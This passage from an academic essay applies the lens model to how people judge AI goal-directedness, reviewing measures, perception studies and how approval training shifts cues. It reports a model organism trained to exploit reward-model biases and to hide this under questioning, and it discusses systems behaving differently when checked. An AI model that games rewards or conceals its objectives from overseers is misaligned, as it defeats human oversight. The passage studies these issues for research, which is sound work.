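As a check, Everitt and colleagues had the models build a tower that collapsed partway through, and recorded how high they built anyway. They treat willingness to try again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. It may well be, but it is also very close to new attempts, one of the two cues in the repair example. If a researcher used rebuilding as the criterion and new attempts as a cue, the cue's ecological validity would be high almost by definition, and R_e would be a poor measure of how informative transcripts are.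 The criterion should come from different tasks, or at least from outcomes that the cues do not already count.

### Goals fixed by construction

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving a system a goal themselves. In an "auditing game", four teams of people investigated a language model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar system from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download.

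The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then used direct preference optimization to favour answers that exploited more of the biases, leaving out five as a test. The model also came to exploit those five more often. This is decent evidence that it had learned a general aim, not just a list of habits, although it had already been trained on descriptions of all the biases. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well. So even when researchers design the goal, they have to check that the model acquired it.

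Finally, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist questions about its objective. It then almost never confessed, but it exploited the biases about as much as before. Its goal had apparently stayed the same, though anyone judging it by the model's statements would have seen a large change. Only a criterion independent of those statements can reveal this.

Developers can also put a goal in a system's instructions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion chatbot, for about a month. Before each session, one language model read the earlier conversations and wrote goals for the next, such as exploring why the person felt guilty about accepting favours. A second model held the conversation. It also had instructions to pursue topics in depth or to change the subject often, depending on the date. Participants knew that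 Day was an AI system but not that it had these goals. Afterwards, interviewers went through each participant's chats with them, showed them excerpts from other people's chats, and finally revealed Day's goals and its notes on that participant.

Half of the participants (11 of 22) said that Day sometimes felt as if it had its own agenda. The study had no chatbot without goals, so nobody knows how many people would have said the same about one, and the 50 percent can't be treated as a success rate. Achievement is undefined because the criterion never varied. The results also come from interview comments rather than ratings, and two researchers coded the comments by discussing them until they agreed. The researchers knew what Day's instructions contained but not how fully it followed them, and Everitt's results suggest that full compliance can't be assumed.

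The reveal changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations, but in different ways. One decided that Day had been the "mastermind". Others had thought that Day was learning what they liked, and now saw a fixed pattern. Many still said afterwards that it had "wanted depth". The participants knew the same facts about Day's instructions but disagreed about whether a goal that somebody else wrote counts as the chatbot's own. If researchers ask only how goal-directed a system is, such disagreements will show up as differences between raters, so they should tell raters which meaning they intend.

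### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse example. If the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, and an observer can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it is searching for cheese or wandering.

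MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is always zero for a goal the agent cannot affect, which covers the grid without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. Both claims are mathematically correct. MEG is best understood as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about what the mouse is after, so finding out requires observing the mouse in a grid with cheese.

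Rajcic and Søgaard allow that Everitt's measure might in theory handle some of their cases. But where full effort and random choice lead to the same result, its formula gives 0/0, so the case has no score. A lens model study can avoid this problem by leaving out tasks where nothing the agent does can change the result, such as a repair job whose test is broken and rejects every program.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. In one of MacDermott's own experiments, agents that were optimal for reaching any square in a large goal region always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the one they were optimizing for.

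Changing the environment can rule out some descriptions of an AI's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This suggests that "reaching the goal square" was not quite a complete description of what attracted the model.

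No set of experiments can separate every pair of possible goals, because some situations always remain untested. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Bellot and others that proves limits on what behaviour can reveal, particularly when an agent has a wrong picture of the world or its circumstances change. A lens model study doesn't need to distinguish every possible goal. For example, if the criterion and the question to raters both specify the goal of making the program pass its test, the researcher can leave open whether the agent is also trying to please the user.

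Rajcic and Søgaard's third problem arises when there are several agents. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The causal model behind MEG then contains loops, and the usual calculation no longer works. Game theory offers alternatives, but they require assumptions about whether the mice compete or cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This problem matters little for an agent working alone on a copy of a program, but much more for a chatbot like Day, whose users changed their behaviour in response to it. For such systems, a goal fixed by construction is probably the best criterion available, since it doesn't require solving the game.

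Another possible solution is to look inside the system, but Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of that too. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. But the test provides little evidence about a network's activations, the values it computes while working on a particular input. Arghal and colleagues could decode from a model's activations roughly where it represented itself and the goal square, as well as some of its planned moves, and its actions were broadly consistent with what they decoded. Researchers could use such results to avoid penalizing an agent that heads purposefully for the wrong square, but knowing where an agent represents the goal does not establish how strongly it is trying to get there.

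The argument shows that any score is relative to a stated goal, a set of outcomes and an environment, but not that the score is arbitrary once those are fixed. Ecological validity also depends on the population of cases, and it is not considered subjective for that reason. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept the existing measures as tools if researchers are open about their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

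### Goals as interpretations

This dispute reflects an older question about what goals are. On one view, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, a goal is part of an inner state that causes the action. On Dennett's view, as Rajcic and Søgaard present it, goals belong to a level of explanation we use when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or design. Giving a system's reason for acting then means giving the best explanation of what it did, and two different interpretations can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. Philosophers often call views of this kind interpretationism. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goldstein and Lederman among recent work on when we may attribute goals to language models.

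Under interpretationism, the users who kept saying that Day "wanted depth" after reading its instructions were not obviously confused, because this description still predicted what Day would do. Interpretationism also lets people call a system goal-directed without first finding a goal in its weights.

The main worry is that a system might behave well while people are checking it and differently afterwards. An interpretation based on the checks would predict the system's behaviour during them perfectly but be wrong about its later behaviour, which matters most. Interpretationists can reply that the best interpretation has to cover the system's behaviour in all situations, including unobserved ones. That seems right, but it means that a rater's evidence may support a false interpretation, just as it may support a false belief about an inner state. In practice, the two views therefore lead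 to much the same tests.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who adopts Dennett's view gives up on objective measurement. This seems too strong, because how well an interpretation predicts an agent's behavior can be measured objectively. MEG is one way to measure this for a given set of possible goals. Researchers who adopt Dennett's view could also stop each transcript halfway, ask raters what the agent will do next, and score their predictions. If several interpretations are equally good, the study can report achievement against each of them.

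### What each position does to the equation

MEG and Everitt's score both describe an agent's average behaviour, so a score from one run is a noisy estimate. Let λ be the reliability of the criterion, the share of its variance that isn't random error. Such error multiplies every ecological validity by √λ, and R_e and r_a along with them. G stays the same because the criterion's weights all shrink in proportion, and R_s does not involve the criterion. The residual correlation becomes

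C′ = C·√λ·√(1 − R_e²) / √(1 − λ·R_e²)

where C and R_e are the values for an error-free criterion.

Averaging over runs helps if raters are judging agents, because it raises reliability. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, nλ/(1 + (n − 1)λ), where λ is the reliability of one run and n is the number of runs, a reliability of 0.2 for one run rises to 0.88 for the average of 30. If raters are judging single transcripts, the average misses real differences between runs.

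Some evidence suggests that Everitt's score is reliable enough to rank models. The order of the eight models was roughly the same on all four tasks. The collapsing tower gave a similar order except for the Gemini models, and so did the number of height measurements except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But eight models is a small sample, and Everitt and colleagues do not report a reliability coefficient.

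Replacing the criterion changes more than measuring it unreliably does. The table uses the repair example, with invented numbers for the criteria. The first row assumes the original criterion has no error. In the last row, the criterion is how well a system fits an optimizer that repairs the program at the first attempt, so repeated attempts are barely a sign of goal-directedness.

| Criterion | Validity of attempts | Validity of plans | R_e | R_s | G | r_a |
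|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.687 | 0.799 | 0.979 | 0.538 |
| Original, with a reliability of 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.532 | 0.799 | 0.979 | 0.417 |
| Fit to an efficient optimizer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.401 | 0.799 | 0.823 | 0.263 |

The ratings are identical in all three rows, but achievement under the last criterion is less than half its original value. Someone who saw only that row might blame the rater for trusting attempts. A comparison of transcripts from before and after feedback training therefore needs to use the same criterion in both populations and estimate its reliability separately in each. Otherwise, a noisier criterion after training would look like a loss of information in the cues.

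When a goal is fixed by construction, the criterion usually has two values, present or absent. Achievement (r_a) then depends on how common the goal is among the agents. If raters score agents with the goal one standard deviation higher on average than agents without it, r_a is 0.45 when half the agents have the goal and 0.29 when a tenth of them do, although the raters distinguish the two groups equally well. Mean bias is hard to define because the ratings and the criterion are on different scales.

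Someone who rejects every criterion can still study the rater's side, which includes the raw weights, the noise and R_s. They can also replace the criterion with a second rater's scores. The equation still holds, but the second rater's consistency replaces R_e, and r_a becomes the agreement between the two raters. Hammond was in this position with his anaesthesia cases.

Agreement between raters, however, is a poor measure of their accuracy. The judgments of two raters with the weights of the repair example and the same amount of independent noise would correlate at 0.799² = 0.64, even if plans and attempts were unrelated to the agent's goals. Using the average of many raters as the criterion doesn't help, because a cue that misleads all of them would count as valid.

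## The cues people use to judge AI agency

Researchers can study which cues raters rely on even without an agreed criterion. Psychologists began studying this question long before AI by asking what makes a moving dot or triangle seem to want something, and their answers provide a first list of cues. AI transcripts add more cues because an AI agent also writes about what it is doing.

### Cues in movement

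In 1944 Fritz Heider, who gave Brunswik the image of the lens, and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a door. They asked some of the students to write down what happened. Nearly all of them told a story about living beings, with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see human qualities in AI systems, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the film as evidence that very simple figures can seem to have intentions if they behave in the right way. But the shapes did many things at once, so we can't tell from the film which movements mattered.

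Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl (2009) isolated one cue that people relied on heavily to detect chasing, the directness of the pursuer's course. Viewers watched moving discs and had to detect whether one disc, the "wolf", was chasing another, the "sheep". Because the experimenters had programmed the chase, they could score each answer as right or wrong. They varied how far the wolf could stray from a direct course. People spotted the chase easily when the wolf headed almost straight for the sheep, and missed it more often as its course became less direct, even though it was still closing in.

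Babies are sensitive to directness too. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle, until the infants lost interest. Then they took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that the unnecessary detour surprised them. Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey (1998) showed infants a furry object without a face. If it had beeped and flashed in response to what the infants did, they tended to look where it turned, as if it could see. They did so less when it had beeped and flashed at random.

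Heider later proposed another cue, which is whether something reaches the same end by different routes. William James had illustrated this in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. Both move straight towards what attracts them, but if you put a card over the magnet, the filings press against it, while Romeo finds a way round a wall.

All these cues have counterparts in the transcripts of the repair agent.

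| Cue | In moving shapes | In an AI transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Self-started motion | A shape moves off without a push | The agent takes a useful step that nobody requested |
| Efficient path | A shape goes straight unless something is in the way | The agent takes few unnecessary steps, and detours only around real obstacles |
| Same end by different routes | A shape finds another way round a barrier | After a failure the agent tries a different method |
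| Response to others | A shape reacts to what another shape does | The agent changes course after an error message or a reply from the user |

Counting new attempts, one of the example's two cues, gives the same score to an agent that runs the same failing command five times and one that tries five methods, although the first behaves more like the iron filings. Researchers should therefore code repetitions and changes of method separately. Efficiency can also conflict with persistence, so raters who value direct paths could rank the same transcripts differently from raters who value persistence.

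Self-started motion is the hardest cue to apply to AI agents. An agent normally starts only when someone prompts it, so the researcher has to decide which later steps count as its own initiative, given what the prompt asked for.

### Cues in words

Freire and colleagues list coherence, self-reference, emotional expression and apparent responsiveness among the patterns that make readers sense a mind behind a text. They call the effect linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. An early example was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, whose users credited it with understanding because of quite superficial cues.

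Three verbal cues seem especially relevant to goal-directedness:

- A stated plan sets out steps in advance, as the repair agent does before its first repair.
- A stated preference favours one outcome over another, such as keeping the old tests instead of deleting them.
- A first-person intention commits the writer to something, as in "I will keep going until this passes".

Statements of plans often use the first person, but they don't have to. "The next step is to rewrite the parser" states a plan without mentioning a self. Coders should record planning and first-person wording separately, or the regression can't show whether raters respond to the planning or to the word "I".

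Research on moving shapes can't show how people weigh words against behaviour, because the shapes don't use words. In a transcript, an AI agent may write a detailed plan and then take aimless steps, or it may repair a fault very directly without stating a plan. Stated plans are easier than almost any other cue to produce without the behaviour they normally accompany.

Some philosophers think fluent conversation is more than a superficial cue. According to Freire and colleagues, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people soon lose the impression of an agent when they talk to ELIZA but keep it when they talk to a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the illusion. Both sides could accept coherence over a long exchange as a cue whose ecological validity needs measuring.

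People may also have a general tendency to see too much agency. One evolutionary theory holds that our ancestors lost little by mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator, but a great deal by making the opposite mistake. If raters inherited this tendency, the simplest effect would be mean bias, meaning ratings that are too high on average.

### How to measure the weight of a cue

The standard method is policy capturing, which Hammond used to study his clinicians. The researcher fits a separate regression to each rater's scores for many varied transcripts, and the regression weights are that rater's captured policy. To study self-insight, the researcher also asks raters how much each cue mattered to them, for instance by having them divide 100 points among the cues, and compares their answers with the captured weights.

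The method requires a lot of judgments. With two cues measured in standard deviations, the difference between a rater's two estimated weights has a standard error of about

√(2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)))

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the ratings, n is the number of transcripts and ρ is the correlation between the cues. The rater in the repair example has raw weights of 0.4 for attempts and 0.5 for plans, with a noise variance of 0.30 and a cue correlation of 0.3. After 40 transcripts the standard error of the difference is 0.146, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. The researcher could show that the rater uses both cues, since each weight on its own has a standard error of only 0.09, but not which cue the rater trusts more. That would take about 340 transcripts, and with a cue correlation of 0.9 it would take 2,400.

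One way to save effort is to edit the transcripts so that the cues no longer occur together, for example by adding a plan to half of them at random. This gives more precise raw weights, and because the researcher controls the cue, it shows whether the plan itself changes the rating. But editing can create combinations that real agents never produce, which is partly why Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases as they naturally occur. Edited transcripts work for estimating raw weights, but R_s and G should come from unedited ones because both depend on how the cues occur together.

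Another way is to analyse all raters in a single model that estimates the average weight of each cue and how much raters vary around that average. This needs far fewer judgments per person but gives little information about any particular rater.

Stated and captured weights may disagree even when people know which cues they rely on. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, point out that a poor match can come from a lack of self-insight, inconsistent judgment, or a gap between the cues the researcher measures and the qualities the judge has in mind. For example, a rater may say that planning matters most, meaning that the agent's steps fit together, while the researcher counts sentences that announce a plan. The mismatch would then look like a lack of self-insight.

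### What people say they value and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first scored from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI model's responses have qualities such as being factual, safe or creative. Then they held up to seven conversations. In each, up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. The ratings measure approval, not perceived agency, but the problem of comparing stated priorities with actual weights is the same.

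The researchers computed 12 features from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey, and five were properties the survey hadn't mentioned. They then regressed the ratings on all 12, comparing only answers to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation | Survey quality it was meant to match |
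|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked the participants about it. Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, yet cautionary phrases had almost no effect on their ratings. Answers with more of these phrases didn't seem any safer to participants, so the phrases were probably a bad measure of what they meant by safety. Comparing the phrases' weight with participants' stated priorities could therefore wrongly suggest hypocrisy or poor self-knowledge.

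This is a pooled regression, with one set of weights for everybody. To bring in the stated priorities, the researchers let each weight depend on the person:

weight of feature k for person i = β_k + γ_k·S_ik

S_ik is the importance person i said they gave to the matching quality, relative to the other qualities. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. Averaged over the seven features, γ was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no clear sign of self-insight.

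The result changed when Chen and colleagues instead measured each model's qualities by other participants' average impressions of how factual, safe or creative its answers were. The average γ was then 0.85, with a standard error of 0.23. People who said they cared about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it wasn't just due to some models being better overall.

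The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because an average over many people's impressions is more reliable than a count of phrases and describes a model instead of a single answer. The study therefore gives good evidence that self-insight depends on how researchers measure the cues, but it can't show how much insight people have.

Participants' free comments after each conversation were more informative about the weight they gave to length than their rankings of seven abstract qualities, which did not reliably predict it. Some comments asked for shorter or longer answers. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, even when the analysis counted only requests made before those conversations. The coding rules caught only about a fifth of requests about length, so the true relation is hard to estimate.

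Participants' reasons for choosing an answer mostly repeated their impressions of it. Participants who said they chose an answer for a particular quality, such as its creativity, usually also rated it highly on that quality (a standardized association of 0.55), but their stated reasons had almost no association with the matching text feature (0.03). So asking raters why they found an agent goal-directed may reveal little about which cues in the transcript produced that impression. It might be better to ask how much it mattered that the agent changed its method after a failure.

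It was nearly impossible to estimate each person's own weights. Participants rated about 21 answers each on average. When the researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.02. When they fitted one model to everyone at once, they found real differences between people. For length, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 and an average of 0.23. Simulations with differences of that size still gave a correlation between halves below 0.05, so the low correlation doesn't mean that people are all alike. An agency study with 20 transcripts per rater would probably have the same problem.

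### Average attribution across AI systems

Studies of AI agency have mostly measured how much agency people attribute to a system, and have seldom examined which cues they use. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. In it, 975 Americans each saw the names, pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn from a pool of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each entity could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. The agency score was the average of the two ratings.

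A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The AI systems scored from 22 (Jennie, a robotic puppy) to 39 (Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy). The ranking suggests some of the cues people use. Jennie moves realistically and has facial expressions, and people thought it the most capable of feeling among the AI systems but the least capable of planning, so looking alive is evidently not enough for a high score. AgentGPT, which was described as breaking instructions into subtasks, scored a little higher than ChatGPT.

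These are only hints, because the systems also differed in name, appearance and fame. Fourteen systems are too few to separate so many possible causes, and participants judged the systems from descriptions, without seeing them act. The scores are also a poor guide to how people judge today's agents, which many more people have seen in action.

How others describe AI can shift people's overall ratings of its mental capacities. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 people without AI expertise to watch either a video of under five minutes or no video. Everyone then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.89 without a video and 3.37 after one that presented the models as companions. Videos about word prediction or practical uses made no clear difference.

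The wording of the question matters even more than the video. "Working toward a goal" was grouped mostly with thinking and perception capacities, and that group averaged 4.68, while "having intentions" was in a group that also included hunger and fear and averaged 1.66. These are group averages, so the ratings for the two phrases themselves may differ less. Still, researchers who treat the phrases as interchangeable could get very different agency judgments for the same transcript.

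### Experiments that change one cue

People attribute more autonomy to an AI when it is described as having feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In the first, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and others read that it could not. In the second, the descriptions covered only whether Corion could sense and feel. One group read that a cool breeze had given it intense pleasure, and the other read that it had felt nothing.

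The description of feelings raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, although it didn't mention goals or independence. The autonomy questions included whether Corion could control itself and decide its own goals. The description of autonomy raised ratings of sentience by about 30 points. The third and fourth experiments tested all four combinations of the two descriptions. Across all the experiments, sentience had larger effects on average than autonomy.

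These differences are close to cue weights. If a cue is either present or absent, its average raw weight is the difference between the two group averages, and random assignment rules out other explanations for that difference. But each participant read about only one version of Corion, so the data can't be used to estimate any individual's weights. The descriptions were also extreme, giving Corion either "unlimited sensing capacities" or none. An agent that writes "I'm happy to help" gives a far weaker cue. It is not yet known whether such phrases make an agent seem more goal-directed, but these results are a reason to code emotional language in transcripts.

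Competent work also seems to act as a cue. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to judge a tool that appeared to translate English texts into Chinese and back. The tool had a plain text interface and no face, voice or personality. People who thought it more intelligent also rated it higher on capacities such as understanding, anticipating and planning (standardized coefficient 0.65).

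Participants answered all the questions at the same time, so this coefficient doesn't show that seeming intelligent makes a system seem like an agent. The two scales also overlap. The first includes whether the tool can understand the text accurately, while the second, which is supposed to measure agency, includes how well it understands the context and how smart it seems. Some of the association therefore comes from asking almost the same thing twice.

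Participants seem to have taken a translation's accuracy as a sign of agency only where they could recognize it. For simple stories, which made up half of the texts, a version that preserved more of the original scored 6.82 out of 10 on the agency scale, while a version that was merely easy to read scored 5.77. For complex philosophical prose, the scores did not differ reliably, although the more faithful version again kept more of the content. Mao and colleagues collected the two versions' ratings in different periods, so other explanations are possible. But someone who can't read code may well judge the repair agent without noticing how good the repair was, as these participants seem to have done with the difficult prose.

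Competence could be a misleading cue if the criterion is Everitt's measure, which separates an agent's abilities from its use of them. A highly capable agent may still do impressive work while using little of its ability.

The label saying who wrote a text affects how people interpret it, even when the words are identical. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, gave 59 Mandarin speakers short dialogues. In one example, a speaker says they ate fried chicken all day and the other replies, "You ate so healthily!" Half of the participants believed the replies came from a person, and half believed they came from an AI companion. Afterwards, they classified each mismatched reply as ironic, polite, a misunderstanding or something else.

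With the AI label, the odds that a participant called a reply ironic fell to about a fifth (β = −1.52). The odds that they called it a misunderstanding rose about 18-fold (β = 2.89), though with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 69. Irony was still the more common answer in the AI group, with 634 replies against 455, so people were still willing to see intentions in AI. Consistent with the drop in irony judgments, brain recordings showed a weaker late response to ironic replies under the AI label, in a signal that researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning.

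An AI label could lower every attribution of intention, or it could change how much weight people give to what the text contains. Rao and colleagues' categories can't separate these possibilities, because participants had to explain only the replies that seemed not to fit. If every transcript in a study carries the label, researchers can't estimate a weight for it because it doesn't vary. Its effect is mixed into the average rating and perhaps into the weights of the other cues. Weights estimated from judgments of people may therefore not hold for AI.

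| Study | What differed between cases | Cases per rater | What the results estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zheng and Zhu | Text features of answers | About 21 answers | Average cue weights for approval scores, and how much people differ |
| Ladak and colleagues | The entity | 13 entities | Average agency attributed to each entity |
| Chen, Kim and colleagues | The video people saw | Language models in general | Average effect of a portrayal |
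| Pauketat and colleagues | Descriptions of autonomy and sentience | 1 fictional assistant | Average effect of each description |
| Mao and colleagues | The version of the translation | 1 tool, 2 texts | Average effect of the version, and correlations between ratings |
| Rao and colleagues | The label on the replies | 40 ironic replies under one label | Average effect of the label |

Only the first study in the table estimates weights for features of AI-written text, and its raters judged quality rather than agency. None of the six studies regresses agency judgments on coded features of a transcript, so the weights people give to plans, preferences and new attempts can only be inferred from related evidence.

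An agency study could copy one step of the PRISM analysis almost unchanged. After each conversation, participants rated how factual, creative or helpful their favourite answer had seemed, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu regressed those ratings on the text features. Longer answers seemed more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names, which was meant to capture that quality, made almost no difference. All the associations were weak, at 0.09 or less in standard units, possibly because people rated only answers they had already chosen. A study of the repair agent could ask about goal-directedness instead and have raters score every transcript, including those they disliked. It should also code length as a cue, since a transcript may seem more purposeful simply because it is long.

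## How training on approval changes the cues

People in the PRISM study gave longer answers higher ratings, so a system trained on those ratings would probably learn to write longer answers. If raters in a later study take length as a sign of purpose, the system will seem more goal-directed to them, even though nobody trained it to seem that way. The size of such an effect depends on how the cue relates to what training rewards and on how training changes the system's outputs.

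### Approval and agency

Feedback training raises the approval score, A. The agency judgment, Y, is the score raters give later, when a researcher asks them how goal-directed the system is. The two scores may come from different people answering different questions. The training algorithm has no access to Y or to the criterion, g (lower case to distinguish it from matching, G). Whether a cue x becomes more or less common therefore depends on its relation to approval, not on how heavily agency raters rely on it.

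Training on approval can make a cue more or less common. If people prefer answers that open with a plan, plans will become more common. If a developer instructs raters to mark down answers in which the system claims to want something, such claims will become rarer, and the system may deny that it has goals while behaving much as before. For example, after Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to resist questions about its objective, its confessions nearly vanished, but it still pursued the objective.

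Training on approval can make a cue more common even if every rater is indifferent to it. For example, plans tend to occur in long answers, so if raters reward length, plans will correlate with approval and may become more common too.

In practice, A usually comes from a reward model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two gaps between what developers intend and what they get. The formal objective is only a proxy for the intention, and the trained model doesn't fully satisfy even that objective, because its size, data and computing power are limited. The first gap matters most for cues. If the reward model overrates plans, plans will become more common regardless of what the people who supplied the original ratings thought of them.

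### Reweighting existing outputs

In the mildest case, training only makes some of the system's existing outputs more likely and others less so. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, analyse this case. Their method, PACE, uses a set of items that several people have rated to forecast how much human-rated quality will improve when developers gently optimize a proxy such as a reward model. They model the optimization by multiplying each output's probability by exp(t·A) and rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one:

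π_t(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(t·A(y)) / E[exp(t·A)]

The number t is the strength of the training. If one output scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^t. The formula is also the exact solution of the penalized training objective, with t = 1/β, for an idealized system that can represent any distribution of outputs.

For any quantity f that can be measured on an output, its average changes with t at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. Near the starting point, this gives

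mean of f after training ≈ mean of f before + t·Cov(f, A)

Choi and colleagues use this result for quality ratings. Extending it to agency cues is a simple derivation, not one of their findings. If f is the number of stated plans, that number increases when its covariance with approval is positive and decreases when the covariance is negative.

The strength of training can be measured by d, the KL divergence of the trained system from the starting system. To first order, training moves a cue by √(2d) times its correlation with approval, in standard deviations of the cue. At d = 0.10, the largest divergence in Choi and colleagues' main tests of their forecasts, a cue that correlates 0.6 with approval moves by 0.27 standard deviations.

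Training on approval may leave correlations unchanged. Suppose that approval, the cues and goal-directedness are jointly normal. The logarithm of their density is quadratic, and multiplying the density by exp(t·A) adds only a linear term to it. This moves the peak but doesn't change the curvature, so every variance and covariance stays the same. Each mean shifts by t times its covariance with approval. In this idealized case, training can make plans much more common in the transcripts while they remain as good a sign of goal-directedness as before.

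Real cues are often far from normally distributed. Suppose the repair agent states a preference in 20 percent of its transcripts, and that these transcripts score one point lower on average, with the same spread. With t = 1, their share drops to 8.4 percent. (The first-order formula would give 4 percent, so it is inaccurate at this strength.) An ecological validity of 0.30 for stated preferences before training would fall to 0.21, assuming that approval has no other connection with goal-directedness. Transcripts with and without a stated preference still differ in goal-directedness by as much as before, but the cue accounts for less of the overall variation because fewer transcripts contain it.

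The relevant covariance is between a cue and approval among answers to the same prompt, because developers choose the prompts and training can't make easy tasks more common. Suppose that agents write more plans on difficult tasks and that their work on those tasks gets lower ratings. Plans might then correlate negatively with approval across all transcripts, even though raters prefer the transcript with a plan on any given task. In that case, training would make plans more common. Choi and colleagues mostly reweight a whole pool of items, which can change the mix of prompts, so their figures don't transfer directly.

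An actual training algorithm also achieves less than the formula allows. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. At the same distance from the starting system, the reward model's score rose about half as much as under ideal reweighting (0.021 against 0.042). The covariance formula may therefore predict the direction of a cue's change more reliably than its size.

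### Keeping only the top-rated outputs

Developers can select more strongly for approval by sampling many outputs, keeping those with the highest approval scores and training the system to imitate them. Approval varies less among the outputs they keep, because those all score well. Let k be the share of approval's variance that this selection removes. If approval is normally distributed, k is 0.64 when developers keep the top half of outputs and 0.80 when they keep the top sixth. If they instead keep the better of two random outputs, k is 0.32, and if they keep the best of ten, it is 0.66.

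The effect on a cue's validity follows from splitting the cue and the criterion into a part that approval predicts and a remainder. Selection on approval shrinks the first part and leaves the remainder alone, as long as the relations are linear and the remainders vary in the same way at every level of approval. The covariance between goal-directedness and the cue becomes

Cov′(g, x) = Cov(g, x) − k·Cov(g, A)·Cov(x, A)/Var(A)

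The variances change in the same way, so Var′(x) = Var(x) − k·Cov(x, A)²/Var(A), and likewise for g. Psychologists use the same algebra to study admissions tests. When a university admits only applicants with high scores, the scores predict grades less well among its students than they would among all applicants. The application to agency is again a derivation. The numbers in the table are invented, with k set to 0.8 and plans starting at a validity of 0.50.

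| Correlation of plans with approval | Correlation of goal-directedness with approval | Validity of plans after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.79 |

Plans become more common by about 0.9 standard deviations in every row, but their validity can fall by two fifths or rise by more than half, depending on the row. In the first row, raters approve of both plans and goal-directed behaviour, so an aimless transcript can survive selection only if it has something else in its favour, such as many plans. These transcripts weaken the link between plans and goal-directedness. In the last row, raters dislike goal-directed behaviour, so a very goal-directed transcript needs many plans to survive, which strengthens the link.

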